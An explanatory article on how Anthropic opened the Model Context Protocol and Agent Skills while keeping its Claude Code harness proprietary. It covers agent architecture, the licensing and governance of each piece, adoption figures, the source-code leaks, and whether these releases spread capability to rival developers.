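# Anthropic's open agent protocols and its proprietary Claude Code harness

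## The parts of a coding agent and what it means to open them

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of language models. A language model on its own only produces text. To make one carry out work on a computer, a developer has to surround it with other software, and people call the combination an agent. Since late 2024 Anthropic has published several pieces of this software on different terms. It opened the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent Skills for anyone to use. MCP is a standard for how AI applications connect to outside tools and data, and Agent Skills is a file format for folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task needs them. Claude Code, the coding agent that Anthropic first released in February 2025, has a proprietary licence. Other developers can run the machinery inside it through a library, the Claude Agent SDK (called the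 Claude Code SDK until September 2025), but on Anthropic's terms. Claude Code's source code became public by accident in February 2025 and again in March 2026, after errors in how Anthropic packaged the program.

These choices affect how fast agent capability spreads from one AI developer to others. How much each choice matters depends on what the piece does, which is easiest to see by following a single job through all the pieces.

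### One task, from request to chat message

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, then post the result to the team's Slack channel. The first step comes from Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works*, which includes a turn-by-turn trace. The Slack step is an invented addition.

The model cannot open a file or start a program, so the work begins in the harness, the software around a language model that runs its loop, gives it tools, manages its context and checks its permissions. The harness sends the model text containing the developer's request, some standing instructions, and a list of tools with a description of each. The model's reply contains a request, in a fixed format, to run the project's tests from the command line. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the output, which lists three failures, to the conversation,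 and sends it all back to the model.

On the second turn, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the harness supplies them. On the third, it requests an edit and another run of the tests, and all three tests pass. In Anthropic's version, the fourth reply is plain text, which ends the loop because it contains no tool request. The developer can also limit the number of turns that use tools. With a limit of two, the same model and request would have produced no repair, because the run would have stopped before the edit.

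In the longer version, the agent still has to post a message, and it uses a skill to write it. The skill is a folder of the team's instructions for writing up a fix, which say to give the cause in one line, link to the change, and name the person who owns the code. When the session started, the harness loaded only the skill's name and short description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* calls this the first level of "progressive disclosure". When the model's reply invokes the skill, the harness adds the full instructions to the conversation. The instructions guide how the agent writes the message but don't connect the agent to Slack.

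Claude Code connects to Slack through MCP. A separate program, an MCP server, offers a tool for posting Slack messages. Claude Code passes the model's request to that server, which posts the message and returns a confirmation. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the application containing the model enforces consent and security rules, while the server receives only the information it needs and never the whole conversation.

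Before each of these actions, the harness checks whether the developer's settings allow it. Many developers let test commands run without a permission prompt. The Slack message deserves more care because Claude Code cannot undo it once it is sent. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edit, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these restore points do not cover databases, deployments or any other remote system.

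Removing the parts one at a time shows roughly what each contributes. Without the harness, the developer has a chatbot that suggests a fix to copy in by hand. Without the skill, the agent still sends the message, but in the model's default style. Without the MCP connection, the agent still fixes the tests, and either the developer pastes the result into Slack or the agent posts it by running a script that has the right credentials. So the protocol more often saves someone the work of writing a connector than it makes something possible that wasn't before.

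### The four jobs of a harness

Anthropic distinguishes the harness from the model in its glossary: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." In the example above, the harness has four jobs, and it can do each well or badly.

The loop is the simplest part. It sends text to the model, carries out whatever the reply requests, appends the result and repeats. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classifies a system without a loop as a generator, not an agent, because it answers once and stops.

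Tools are the actions the model can take. Each consists of a description for the model and ordinary code that performs the action. Claude Code comes with tools for reading, editing and searching files, running shell commands, fetching web pages, and starting subagents, which are helper agents, each with its own conversation.

Context management is harder because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and every file and page of test output uses some of it up. Near the limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit instructions from early in the session. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put lasting rules in a project file, CLAUDE.md, which the harness rereads from disk after each summary. Loading skills only when needed saves space in the context window, as does giving a long search to a subagent, which works in its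 own window and returns only a short report.

The last job is permissions, which in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) cover which tools exist, what each may do, where commands run and when a person must approve. Claude Code has several permission modes. In the strictest common one, it asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, a separate classifier model reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

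Researchers disagree on where the harness ends. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts all code and configuration outside the model as harness, including MCP servers and skills. By that definition, Anthropic has opened part of its harness. A narrower definition limits the harness to the four jobs and treats skills and MCP servers as things that plug into it. This definition suits Anthropic's case better because the company sets different terms for the plug-in points and the program itself.

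Harness and model can also come from different companies. Some developers run Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*. The reverse is also common. OpenCode, a rival harness, connects to more than 75 model providers, according to the newsletter AI Central's *Escape Velocity*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents it documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Many companies that sell agents therefore do not train the underlying model. The part they can improve themselves is the software around it, so the terms on that software matter to them.

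### Four permissions

Calling software "open" can mean that people have any of at least four permissions: to read the code, to run it, to change and redistribute it, and to help govern how it develops. A company can grant any of these without the others, so software can be only partly open.

The usual standard for open-source software is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), which sets ten criteria and begins by warning that access to the source code is not enough. An open-source licence must let anyone give the program away or sell it as part of a larger package, change it, and distribute the changed version. It must not exclude any person, group or field of use, including business, so rivals get the same permissions as hobbyists. The source code must also be in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, and it must not be deliberately scrambled.

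Source-available software is code that the public may read but may not freely change or redistribute. Some source-available licences permit much more than reading and forbid only using the code to compete with its owner. That restriction hardly affects hobbyists, but it largely determines what rival developers can build with the code.

The owner of proprietary software keeps the rights to it and grants users some of them by contract, often little more than permission to run the program. Claude Code is proprietary. Anyone can download it, but according to Anthropic's *Overview*, most versions require a Claude subscription or an account on Anthropic's developer platform. The terminal version also supports some outside providers. The categories can overlap, since an owner can publish proprietary code for inspection and still reserve every other right.

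A leak fits none of them, because people can read the code but have no permission to read it and no right to pass it on. The owner can therefore take action against copies that are still public.

Licences don't cover the fourth permission. *Managing sponsored open source communities* (2008), a post by Joel West on the blog Open IT Strategies, describes his and Siobhán O'Mahony's comparison of twelve open-source projects started by companies. The sponsors were more willing to offer transparency (letting others watch) than accessibility (letting others have a say). MCP offers some of both. Its code and specification carry the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, and in July 2025 the project set up a formal process for anyone to propose changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, though, the lead maintainers can veto any decision. Agent Skills is also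 open to outside contributions, according to the format's website.

A say in governance matters more for a protocol than for an open-source program. A developer who dislikes a program's direction can copy it and carry on alone, but copying and changing a protocol produces a private version that nobody else's tools support. Because a specification is implemented rather than run, the relevant permission is the one to write software that follows it, which both MCP and Agent Skills grant.

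### Capability spillover and mere popularity

Capability spillover is a gain in what other developers' AI systems can do that results from one developer's releases, products or leaks. A release counts only if those systems can do more, or can do it sooner, than they could have without it. This is hard to establish, mostly because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

A small company might build an agent on somebody else's model and want it to post to Slack. When Anthropic launched MCP, it also released ready-made servers for Slack, Google Drive, GitHub and a few other systems (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). If the company gets its agent posting in a week with the Slack server, and writing its own connector would have taken a month, the three weeks saved are spillover. If its engineers would have written the connector in the same week, there was no spillover,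 although the company would still be counted among MCP's users.

Popularity figures are therefore weak evidence of what a tool adds to an agent. A year after the launch, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its developer libraries and 10,000 active servers. Downloads measure how often a person or an automated process fetched a package, not what it enabled any agent to do. Stars on GitHub, the code-hosting site, are even weaker evidence. OpenCode gained 18,000 of them in the two weeks after January 9, 2026, when Anthropic began rejecting Claude subscription logins from rival harnesses. That is good evidence of interest in OpenCode, and perhaps of irritation with Anthropic, but not of any improvement in OpenCode's code.

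Adoption, however, matters more for a protocol than for a program. An agent that supports MCP gains nothing if nobody has written servers for it to connect to. Spillover through MCP therefore requires wide use, but showing that it occurred also requires evidence of what the users gained.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the March 2026 leak exposed around 500,000 lines of Claude Code, though not the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nolan wrote that a competitor could study the harness and improve its own product. That would be spillover, but it is a possibility and not yet a finding. According to AI Central's *Anthropic Goes Open Source*, developers in China published detailed analyses of how the leaked code coordinates its subagents. Shrivastava, in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, reports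 that a South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, rebuilt the core of the program in Python within hours. These reports show that knowledge spread, but not that anyone's agent became more capable. Other harnesses, including OpenCode, were already available, so there was less to gain from the leak.

The comparison also applies to restrictions. Anthropic's block on subscription logins removed one way to reach Claude from a rival harness, but it didn't change OpenCode's code or its connections to other model providers. So the block probably affected OpenCode users' expenses and convenience more than what their agents could do.

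### Releases, leaks and changes of terms, November 2024 to July 2026

Two of the exact dates below come from secondary sources. Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* gives the date of MCP's launch, and *Agent Skills (agentskills.io)*, a developer's personal overview, gives the date the skills format was opened.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2024 | Anthropic publishes MCP as an open standard | Forkast |
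| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code; an early version exposes its source code, and Anthropic takes the code down | Nolan |
| July 31, 2025 | MCP's maintainers adopt formal governance and a public process for proposals | Model Context Protocol |
| December 9, 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the nonprofit Linux Foundation | Model Context Protocol |
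| December 18, 2025 | Anthropic releases Agent Skills as an open standard | *Agent Skills (agentskills.io)* |
| January 9, 2026 | Anthropic starts rejecting Claude subscription logins from rival harnesses | AI Central |
| February 19, 2026 | Anthropic amends its terms to prohibit such logins | AI Central |
| March 31, 2026 | Claude Code version 2.1.88 exposes the full source code; Anthropic sends takedown notices against copies | AI Central, Shrivastava |
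| July 28, 2026 | Date of a new version of the MCP specification | Model Context Protocol |

Within 31 days in the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation, opened Agent Skills and blocked rival harnesses from using its subscriptions. Anthropic was opening some parts of the agent while closing others, which does not look like a gradual shift from open to closed.

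## The Model Context Protocol and its transfer to a foundation

MCP is the part of the agent that Anthropic opened first and most completely. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all built it into their products within about a year, and its legal home is now a nonprofit foundation that OpenAI helped set up. The protocol does a fairly narrow job for an agent, which limits how much capability those companies gained from it.

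### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application, such as Claude Code or the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each outside system, the host creates a client, a component that keeps a connection to a single server. The server can run on the user's machine or on a remote one that the client reaches over HTTP.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, a server can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the model can call. Resources are data, such as the contents of a file, and prompts are reusable templates for working with the model. A database server might offer a tool that runs queries, a resource that describes the tables, and a prompt with a few examples of good queries.

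Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run a named function. Each request has a method name, parameters and an id, and the reply repeats the id so that the client can match the two. The client calls the method `tools/list` to get the name, plain-language description and input specification of each tool on the server. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives them to the model. When the model's output contains a tool request, the host passes it to the right client, which sends `tools/call` to the server.

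The Slack message from the earlier example would look roughly like this in the current version of the protocol, with an invented tool name and text:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "post_message",
   "arguments": {"channel": "team", "text": "Fixed the tests in auth.ts"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
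     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The server posts the message and replies:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 3,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Message posted"}]}}
```

Until July 2026, a client had to send an `initialize` message before any of this, giving its name, protocol version and capabilities. A remote server could reply with a session ID, which every later request had to include and which tied the client to the machine that issued it. The version dated 2026-07-28, the latest as of early December 2026, removed both the opening exchange and the session. Every request now carries the version and capabilities in the `_meta` block above, and a client can send `server/discover` to learn a server's abilities in advance. Popular servers are now cheaper and easier to run because, according to the release candidate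 notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any machine in a server's fleet can answer any request, so the operator no longer needs a shared store of sessions.

Servers can also request input from the client. Before deleting files, for example, a server can return a confirmation question instead of a result, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. An older feature, sampling, lets a server request text from the host's model, so the server's author doesn't have to arrange access to one. The July version deprecated sampling. It will keep working for at least a year, but the maintainers now tell server authors to connect directly to a model provider.

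### 120 connectors or 26 implementations

Suppose six AI applications each need to work with the same twenty services. Without a shared standard, developers have to write 6 × 20 = 120 connectors, one for each pair. With a standard, they write a client for each application and a server for each service, or 6 + 20 = 26 pieces of software. For M applications and N services, a standard replaces M × N connectors with M + N clients and servers.

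The saving depends on how many applications take part. With one application and twenty services, the standard requires 21 pieces and custom connectors require 20, so a protocol that only Claude used would have saved nothing on this count. With two applications, the standard requires 22 pieces and custom connectors require 40. A seventh application would need twenty more custom connectors, or a single client under the standard. Applications that adopt the standard late therefore gain a great deal for little work, and Anthropic's competitors make many of them.

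The example slightly overstates the standard's advantage because it assumes that every application needs every service. If each of the six applications needed only four of the twenty services, there would be 24 custom connectors, slightly fewer than 26. The pieces also differ in size. A Slack server still has to contain the code that posts to Slack, but developers don't have to write that code six times. The standard also moves work from application developers to whoever writes the servers, often the company that owns the service.

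### The release of November 2024

When Anthropic launched MCP, it said that every new data source needed its own custom implementation, which left even the best models cut off from useful data. Its stated aim was to "help frontier models produce better, more relevant responses," which covers frontier models in general and not only Claude. In the launch post, Anthropic also invited developers of other AI tools to build with the protocol.

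Anthropic launched MCP with a specification and software development kits (SDKs, libraries that handle the protocol's messages), support for local servers in the Claude Desktop app, and a public collection of servers. The collection included servers for Slack, Google Drive, GitHub, Git, the database Postgres and the browser-control tool Puppeteer. The payments company Block and the company Apollo had already integrated MCP, and the programming-tool makers Zed, Replit, Codeium and Sourcegraph were working to integrate it. Anthropic also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its model at the time, could write new servers quickly.

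The launch post called MCP open source without naming a licence. The kits carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The TypeScript kit was still under MIT in December 2025, according to licenses.dev's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk v1.25.1*. The project began moving to Apache 2.0 the following month, according to the Japanese-language blogger koic's *MCPがApache 2.0へのライセンス移行を開始した*. Apache 2.0 adds an explicit patent licence from contributors. The move covers new code and any older code whose contributors agree, so the Linux distribution Debian records both licences for the Ruby kit. Both licences meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, so the change made little difference to what a rival could do, apart from the added protection against patent claims.

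### Adoption by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

Microsoft was the first of the three to announce support. *Introducing Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Copilot Studio* added the protocol to Microsoft's tool for building business agents on March 19, 2025, and the feature became generally available on May 29. OpenAI followed on March 26. Its announcement to developers, quoted in Willison (2025), covered the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, and promised support in the ChatGPT desktop app and the company's API. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) described Anthropic as OpenAI's best-funded startup rival.

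In April 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called MCP "a good protocol" and promised support in the Gemini models and their SDK, Neowin reported. All three companies had thus committed to a competitor's standard within five months of its launch.

They also began to supply servers. In March 2025 Microsoft released Playwright MCP, which lets a model operate web pages. In December 2025 *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services* (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025) introduced servers that Google itself runs for Google Maps, its BigQuery database and two of its cloud computing services. Developers previously had to install and maintain community-built servers for Google's services. Google's new servers use the common protocol, so Claude can connect to them just as Gemini can. Claude has therefore also gained capabilities from companies that compete with Anthropic.

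The published usage figures measure different things. Most come from Anthropic or from the project's maintainers, whose two leaders work there.

| Date | Figure | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 97 million SDK downloads a month | Anthropic | Python and TypeScript kits |
| December 2025 | More than 10,000 servers | Anthropic | Active public servers; no method given |
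| July 2026 | More than 400 million SDK downloads a month | Anthropic | Kits not listed |
| July 2026 | Close to 500 million SDK downloads a month | Model Context Protocol | Main kits: TypeScript, Python, Go and C# |
| July 2026 | More than 950 servers | Anthropic | Servers listed in Claude's own directory |
| September 2026 | 15,976 contributors, 2,996 organisations | Agentic AI Foundation | Development activity across the project |

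The December figures appear in Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, and the July ones in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Downloads rose four- or fivefold in under eight months. A small part of the increase may come from counting kits for more languages, since the December figure covered two and the maintainers' July figure covers four.

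The contributor total is more doubtful. Its source, Agentic AI Foundation's *Model Context Protocol*, dates the project's first commit (a recorded code change) to July 2019, more than five years before MCP existed. The total probably includes people who worked on older code that later became part of the project.

The directory figure may be the most useful in the table because every entry is a service that somebody connected. Claude's directory grew from just over 75 connectors in December 2025 to more than 950 the following July. There is little data on actual use beyond what individual companies report. In the July release announcement, Austin Parker of the software company Honeycomb said that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries, and credited MCP. Honeycomb is a single company with a product to promote, but its figure measures work that agents did.

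### Who decides since the donation

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The new fund is part of the Linux Foundation, which also hosts the Linux kernel and many other shared software projects. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the fund with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg. All eight are platinum members, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's launch announcement. Block contributed its agent, goose, and OpenAI (2025) contributed AGENTS.md, a simple format for giving agents project-specific instructions. The Agentic AI Foundation later announced 97 more members and a governing board chaired by David Nalley.

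When it donated MCP, Anthropic said the project's governance model would "remain unchanged", and it mostly has. But the donation made MCP a unit of LF Projects, LLC, a company in the Linux Foundation group, and the project is now subject to that company's policies, including its trademark guidelines. Contributors keep the copyright in their own work.

Anyone can propose a change to the specification, but a small group of named people makes the technical decisions. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. The two Lead Maintainers, a role the project calls "Benevolent Dictator for Life", can veto decisions. Under the rules as they stood in early December 2026, seats belong to individuals, not their employers, so joining the foundation does not give a company a vote on the protocol. By contrast, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in May 2025 that Microsoft and GitHub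 had joined the MCP steering committee as companies.

At least four of MCP's eight Core Maintainers, counting the two Lead Maintainers, work at Anthropic. The Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who invented MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, and Den Delimarsky. Spahr-Summers has since stepped back. Delimarsky became the second Lead Maintainer in April 2026, four months after the donation, when Clare Liguori of AWS also joined the Core Maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Of the other Core Maintainers, Peter Alexander works at Anthropic, according to Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*, and the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists Paul Carleton there too.

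Anthropic's staff hold four of the eight votes, so they cannot win a contested vote without outside support. Their influence comes from powers that only the Lead Maintainers hold. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers, according to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's rules on promotion, and only they can propose amendments to the governance rules. An amendment then needs the approval of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers, which is six of eight, and of LF Projects. LF Projects can therefore block a change to the rules but not propose one. In practice, only an Anthropic employee can propose an amendment to MCP's governance today.

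*Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025), drafted four days before the donation, sets out how to replace a Lead Maintainer and amend the rules. Because seats belong to individuals rather than their employers, Anthropic would not automatically keep either of the top two positions if its holder changed jobs.

Other companies do shape the protocol. AWS contributed Tasks, a feature for long-running jobs that is now one of the first official extensions. The maintainers say removing sessions was one of the changes developers requested most. The open process worked in both cases, but everyone wanted roughly the same thing, so these examples are little evidence of what would happen if Anthropic and its competitors disagreed.

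The licence gives the strongest protection in that case, because competitors could copy the specification and continue it under another name. A small developer's copy would attract no servers, but OpenAI, Google and Microsoft together control enough popular applications that server authors would probably follow them. Anthropic's veto is therefore weaker than it appears, at least for any decision bad enough to unite the others against it.

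The latest revision, the fifth release of the specification, broke compatibility in several places but also limits how abruptly the protocol can change. The new lifecycle policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, and new proposals cannot become final until the project's public test suite includes a matching test. ITmedia's *MCPが最新ロードマップを発表* summarises an August 2026 roadmap that prioritises long-running agents, simpler connections to local servers, identities for agents that act without a person present, clearer tool results and better development kits.

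### What a rival can do with it

MCP fully grants three of the four permissions, to read, run and change it, including for commercial products. It only partly grants the fourth, to help govern it, because two people with the same employer make the final decisions.

These permissions cover the protocol, not everything that uses it. Google's BigQuery server, for example, runs on Google's machines under Google's terms, and users need an account with Google. Host applications such as Claude Desktop and Claude Code are separate products with their own licences.

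Within those limits, a rival that builds a new agent can add one MCP client and connect to essentially any public server built with Claude in mind, provided the service accepts the agent's users. That includes most of the roughly 950 servers in Claude's directory, and the rival doesn't need Anthropic's permission.

Not all of this access counts as spillover, because developers could already connect models to outside services before MCP. GitHub built the early version of its Copilot assistant on function calling, OpenAI's method for letting a model request an external function, and describes the integrations of that period as fragmented and brittle. The work that MCP saves has also been shrinking. Anthropic said as early as March 2025 that some integrations took less than an hour, and coding agents have become much better since. A rival that wanted a Slack connector in late 2026 could have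 an agent write one. The upkeep would be harder to replace, because a service that runs its own server also fixes it when something changes.

Adopting MCP does not give a rival skill in using the tools. According to the architecture overview, MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs or manage the provided context." The protocol delivers a list of tools and carries out the model's requests. Choosing the right tool, filling in its inputs, noticing a wrong result and knowing when to stop all depend on the model and its harness. MCP will carry out a weak model's mistaken request, such as posting a message to the wrong channel.

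One of the Model Context Protocol's design principles is that servers should be extremely easy to build, so the protocol deliberately leaves complex orchestration and user protection to the host. Its rules for tools recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and each developer has to build the permission prompts for its own application.

If connected servers offer hundreds of tools, the tool descriptions fill the model's context window and it chooses tools less accurately, a problem acknowledged in the August roadmap. Anthropic's solution includes a tool-search feature in its paid API that lets Claude work with thousands of tools. A rival that adopts MCP can use the same servers but faces the same problem, and has to build or buy its own solution. The maintainers plan to add a common method for revealing tools gradually, which would give rivals part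 of the solution.

The July revision moved a little more of the work onto the model. Under the old design, a server could use the session to remember which shopping basket or browser window a user had open. Now the server returns an identifier, which the model has to pass back in later calls. The maintainers report that this often works better than hidden session state, because the model can reason about identifiers and carry them from one tool to another. However, a model that loses track of details will do worse with the same server.

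The protocol can carry some know-how. A good tool description explains when to use the tool, and a server's prompts can include worked examples, so a careful server author helps every agent that connects. But that guidance covers one service at a time, not how a particular team writes up a bug fix or checks a financial report. Agent Skills, Anthropic's other open format, packages that kind of knowledge.

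## Agent Skills: an open file format

A skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header, which must include a name and a description, and continues with instructions in plain text. The skill from the earlier example, which told the agent how to write up a bug fix for Slack, could be as short as this:

```markdown
---
name: fix-summary
description: Writes up a bug fix for the team's Slack channel. Use when a fix has passed its tests.
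---

Write one short message that gives:
- the cause of the bug, in one line
- a link to the change
- the name of the person who owns the code

If the fix changed the database, read references/database.md first.
```

The name can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and the description up to 1,024. The header has four optional fields, for a licence, compatibility notes, extra metadata and a list of allowed tools. The folder can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

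### Loading 50 skills

As in the Slack example, the agent starts a session with only the names and descriptions of its skills, and it reads a skill's instructions when a request matches one. It opens other files only when the instructions call for them, so here it would read database.md only after a fix that changed the database. It can also run a script from the folder without reading it, which keeps the script's code out of the context window.

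Agent Skills' *Specification* budgets about 100 tokens for a skill's name and description and recommends fewer than 5,000 for its instructions. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.) For an agent with 50 skills, all at the 5,000 limit, the totals are:

| Point in the session | Staged loading | Loading all instructions at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 × 100 = 5,000 tokens | 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 tokens |
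| After using one skill | 10,000 | 250,000 |
| After using ten skills | 55,000 | 250,000 |

Loading all 50 skills in full would overflow a 200,000-token context window before the user entered a prompt. Staged loading would use 2.5% of the window at the start, and the two methods would use the same number of tokens only if the job needed 49 of the 50 skills.

Real skills are usually shorter than the limit. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured their own library of 163 research skills. The names and descriptions came to 14,246 tokens and the full instruction files to 482,506, about 34 times as many. At the library's median sizes, 50 skills would take about 3,350 tokens at the start with staged loading and 143,000 without it. Loading all 143,000 would fit in the context window but leave little room for the work.

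Staged loading keeps a skill's full text out of the context window until a job needs it, but a job that needs many skills still uses many tokens. The library comes with 46 worked examples, and the median example names ten skills and needs about 48,000 tokens of descriptions and instructions. Adding all the reference files for those skills would bring the median to about 225,000 tokens, more than the window holds.

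The agent also has to choose a skill from its description alone, and many descriptions are poor. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52.3% of 138,133 public skills gave no guidance on when to use them. In a test on 20,000 of the skills, a keyword search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was defective. This gap is modest, and it could differ for agents such as Claude Code, which choose skills with a language model. The paper's headline figure, that 89.3% of skills violate the official specification, overstates the problem because it counts harmless faults such as repeating the skill's name as a heading.

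### From a Claude feature to a shared format

Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 as a feature of Claude. Shortly before the launch, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, published the contents of Claude's skills folder on GitHub after asking Claude to zip it up. The folder included Anthropic's instructions for working with PDF, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files.

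OpenAI adopted the idea before Anthropic made it a standard. On December 12, Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* that ChatGPT had a skills folder much like Anthropic's, and credited the developer Elias Judin with the discovery. Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, had gained experimental support about two weeks earlier. OpenAI had copied the layout, but its instructions differed. For example, its PDF skill told the model to convert pages to images and look at them.

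Willison also copied a skill folder written by Claude into OpenAI's Codex. The skill was for building plugins for Datasette, Willison's database tool, and GPT-5.2 used it to write a working plugin.

On December 18, 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard, with a specification and a reference software kit. Some of Anthropic's earlier examples do not follow the specification. *Why use Skills*, from October, shows a skill named "PDF Processing", but the specification does not allow capitals or spaces in a name. The standard's website listed Cursor, Amp, Letta, goose, OpenCode, GitHub and Microsoft's VS Code as adopters, and OpenAI's Codex joined them within two days.

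Some observers doubted that the format would spread. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic makes agent Skills an open standard* (2025), the analyst Holger Mueller said that single vendors can rarely set standards by themselves. The following year went against that doubt:

- In February 2026 OpenAI let developers attach skills to requests in its API, as Willison (2026), in *Skills in OpenAI API*, described.
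- In April OpenAI listed skills beside MCP among the common building blocks in its Agents SDK, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026).
- By September nine of the eleven agents whose source code *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined used SKILL.md files. They included Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenHands and OpenClaw.

OpenAI's early adoption makes it harder to argue that the open standard caused this spread. OpenAI needed neither a specification nor a licence, because the format is simple enough to copy from a working example. Publishing the standard probably helped smaller developers more, by giving them a fixed set of rules and some assurance that Anthropic would not object.

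Ten months later, on October 22, 2026, Anthropic donated Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already hosted MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). David Soria Parra of Anthropic said the aim was to let anyone who builds with skills shape the format's future. *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, said at the same event that when a single company controls a project, "open is decided one release at a time". The announcement does not name who will approve changes to the specification. MCP's donation left the final say with two Anthropic employees, so the move to a foundation does not by itself give rivals a vote.

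### What the specification leaves open

The day after the standard came out, Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "heavily under-specified", citing two optional header fields as examples. The metadata field can hold anything, and the specification's only guidance is to choose reasonably unique key names to avoid clashes. The allowed-tools field lists tools that the skill may use without asking the user, but the specification marks it as experimental, with support that may vary between agents.

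Many agents support skills in large part because the specification is small. Any agent that can browse folders and read text files can use a skill, so adding support takes little work. But the small specification also lets two agents support the format and still treat the same skill differently. One might run a skill's git commands without asking the user because the header lists them, while another ignores the field and asks each time. This difference is only a nuisance when the commands are harmless, but a skill's author can't rely on the header to control what the agent does.

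Agents have also extended the format. Kassis and colleagues note that the specification allows six header fields and treats any other as an error, yet *Harness Engineering* found skills in use with extra fields such as `paths`, `requires` and `user-invocable`. The agent Pi deliberately loads skills that contain faults, with a warning. Agents also look for skills in different places, though six of the nine in that study accept a shared folder, `.agents/skills/`.

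*SkillBridge* (2026), a study of skills that break when moved between operating systems, notes that a skill can also fail because its instructions name the wrong command. For instance, a skill that tells the agent to copy text with `pbcopy` works on a Mac but fails on Windows. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) lists differences in tools, context windows and harnesses as other reasons a skill might not transfer. It cites one study in which skills transferred well across models and another, on tasks that combine text and images, with mixed results.

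A bigger specification would fix some of these problems, but testing might help more. The official validator checks only a header's syntax, whereas a new proposal for MCP needs a matching test in a public suite before it becomes final. Kassis and colleagues list six agents that their library supports, but describe portability between agents as intended but untested. Testing it would require running every skill on every agent. Willison's Datasette trial is encouraging but covered only one skill on one pair of agents.

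The standard guarantees that another agent can read a skill, but not that the agent will do the same thing with it.

### The licences on Anthropic's own skills

The Agent Skills specification is open. The project releases its code under Apache 2.0 and its documentation under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse and adapt the text, even commercially, if they give credit. These licences don't cover the skills that people write in the format, so each author chooses a licence for each skill.

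Anthropic's public skills repository has no overall licence, and each folder has its own terms. In September 2026, Public Agent Wiki's *anthropics/skills (Anthropic official skills)*, a third-party reference page, counted 14 skills under Apache 2.0, four with all rights reserved and one with no licence. Rivals can use any of the 14 in commercial products, including the skills for web design, testing web applications and building MCP servers.

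The four reserved skills handle Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files, and Claude's own document features use them. Anthropic describes them in the repository as "source-available, not open source" and says it shares them as a reference for developers who want to see complex skills used in a real product. Their licences refer to the user's agreement with Anthropic, so a developer with no such agreement has no clear permission to use them or to sell a product that includes them.

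These terms already complicate reuse. Kassis and colleagues release their library under the permissive MIT licence, but it includes copies of Anthropic's four document skills, which remain under Anthropic's terms. A company building the whole library into its product would have to handle the licensing of those four skills separately.

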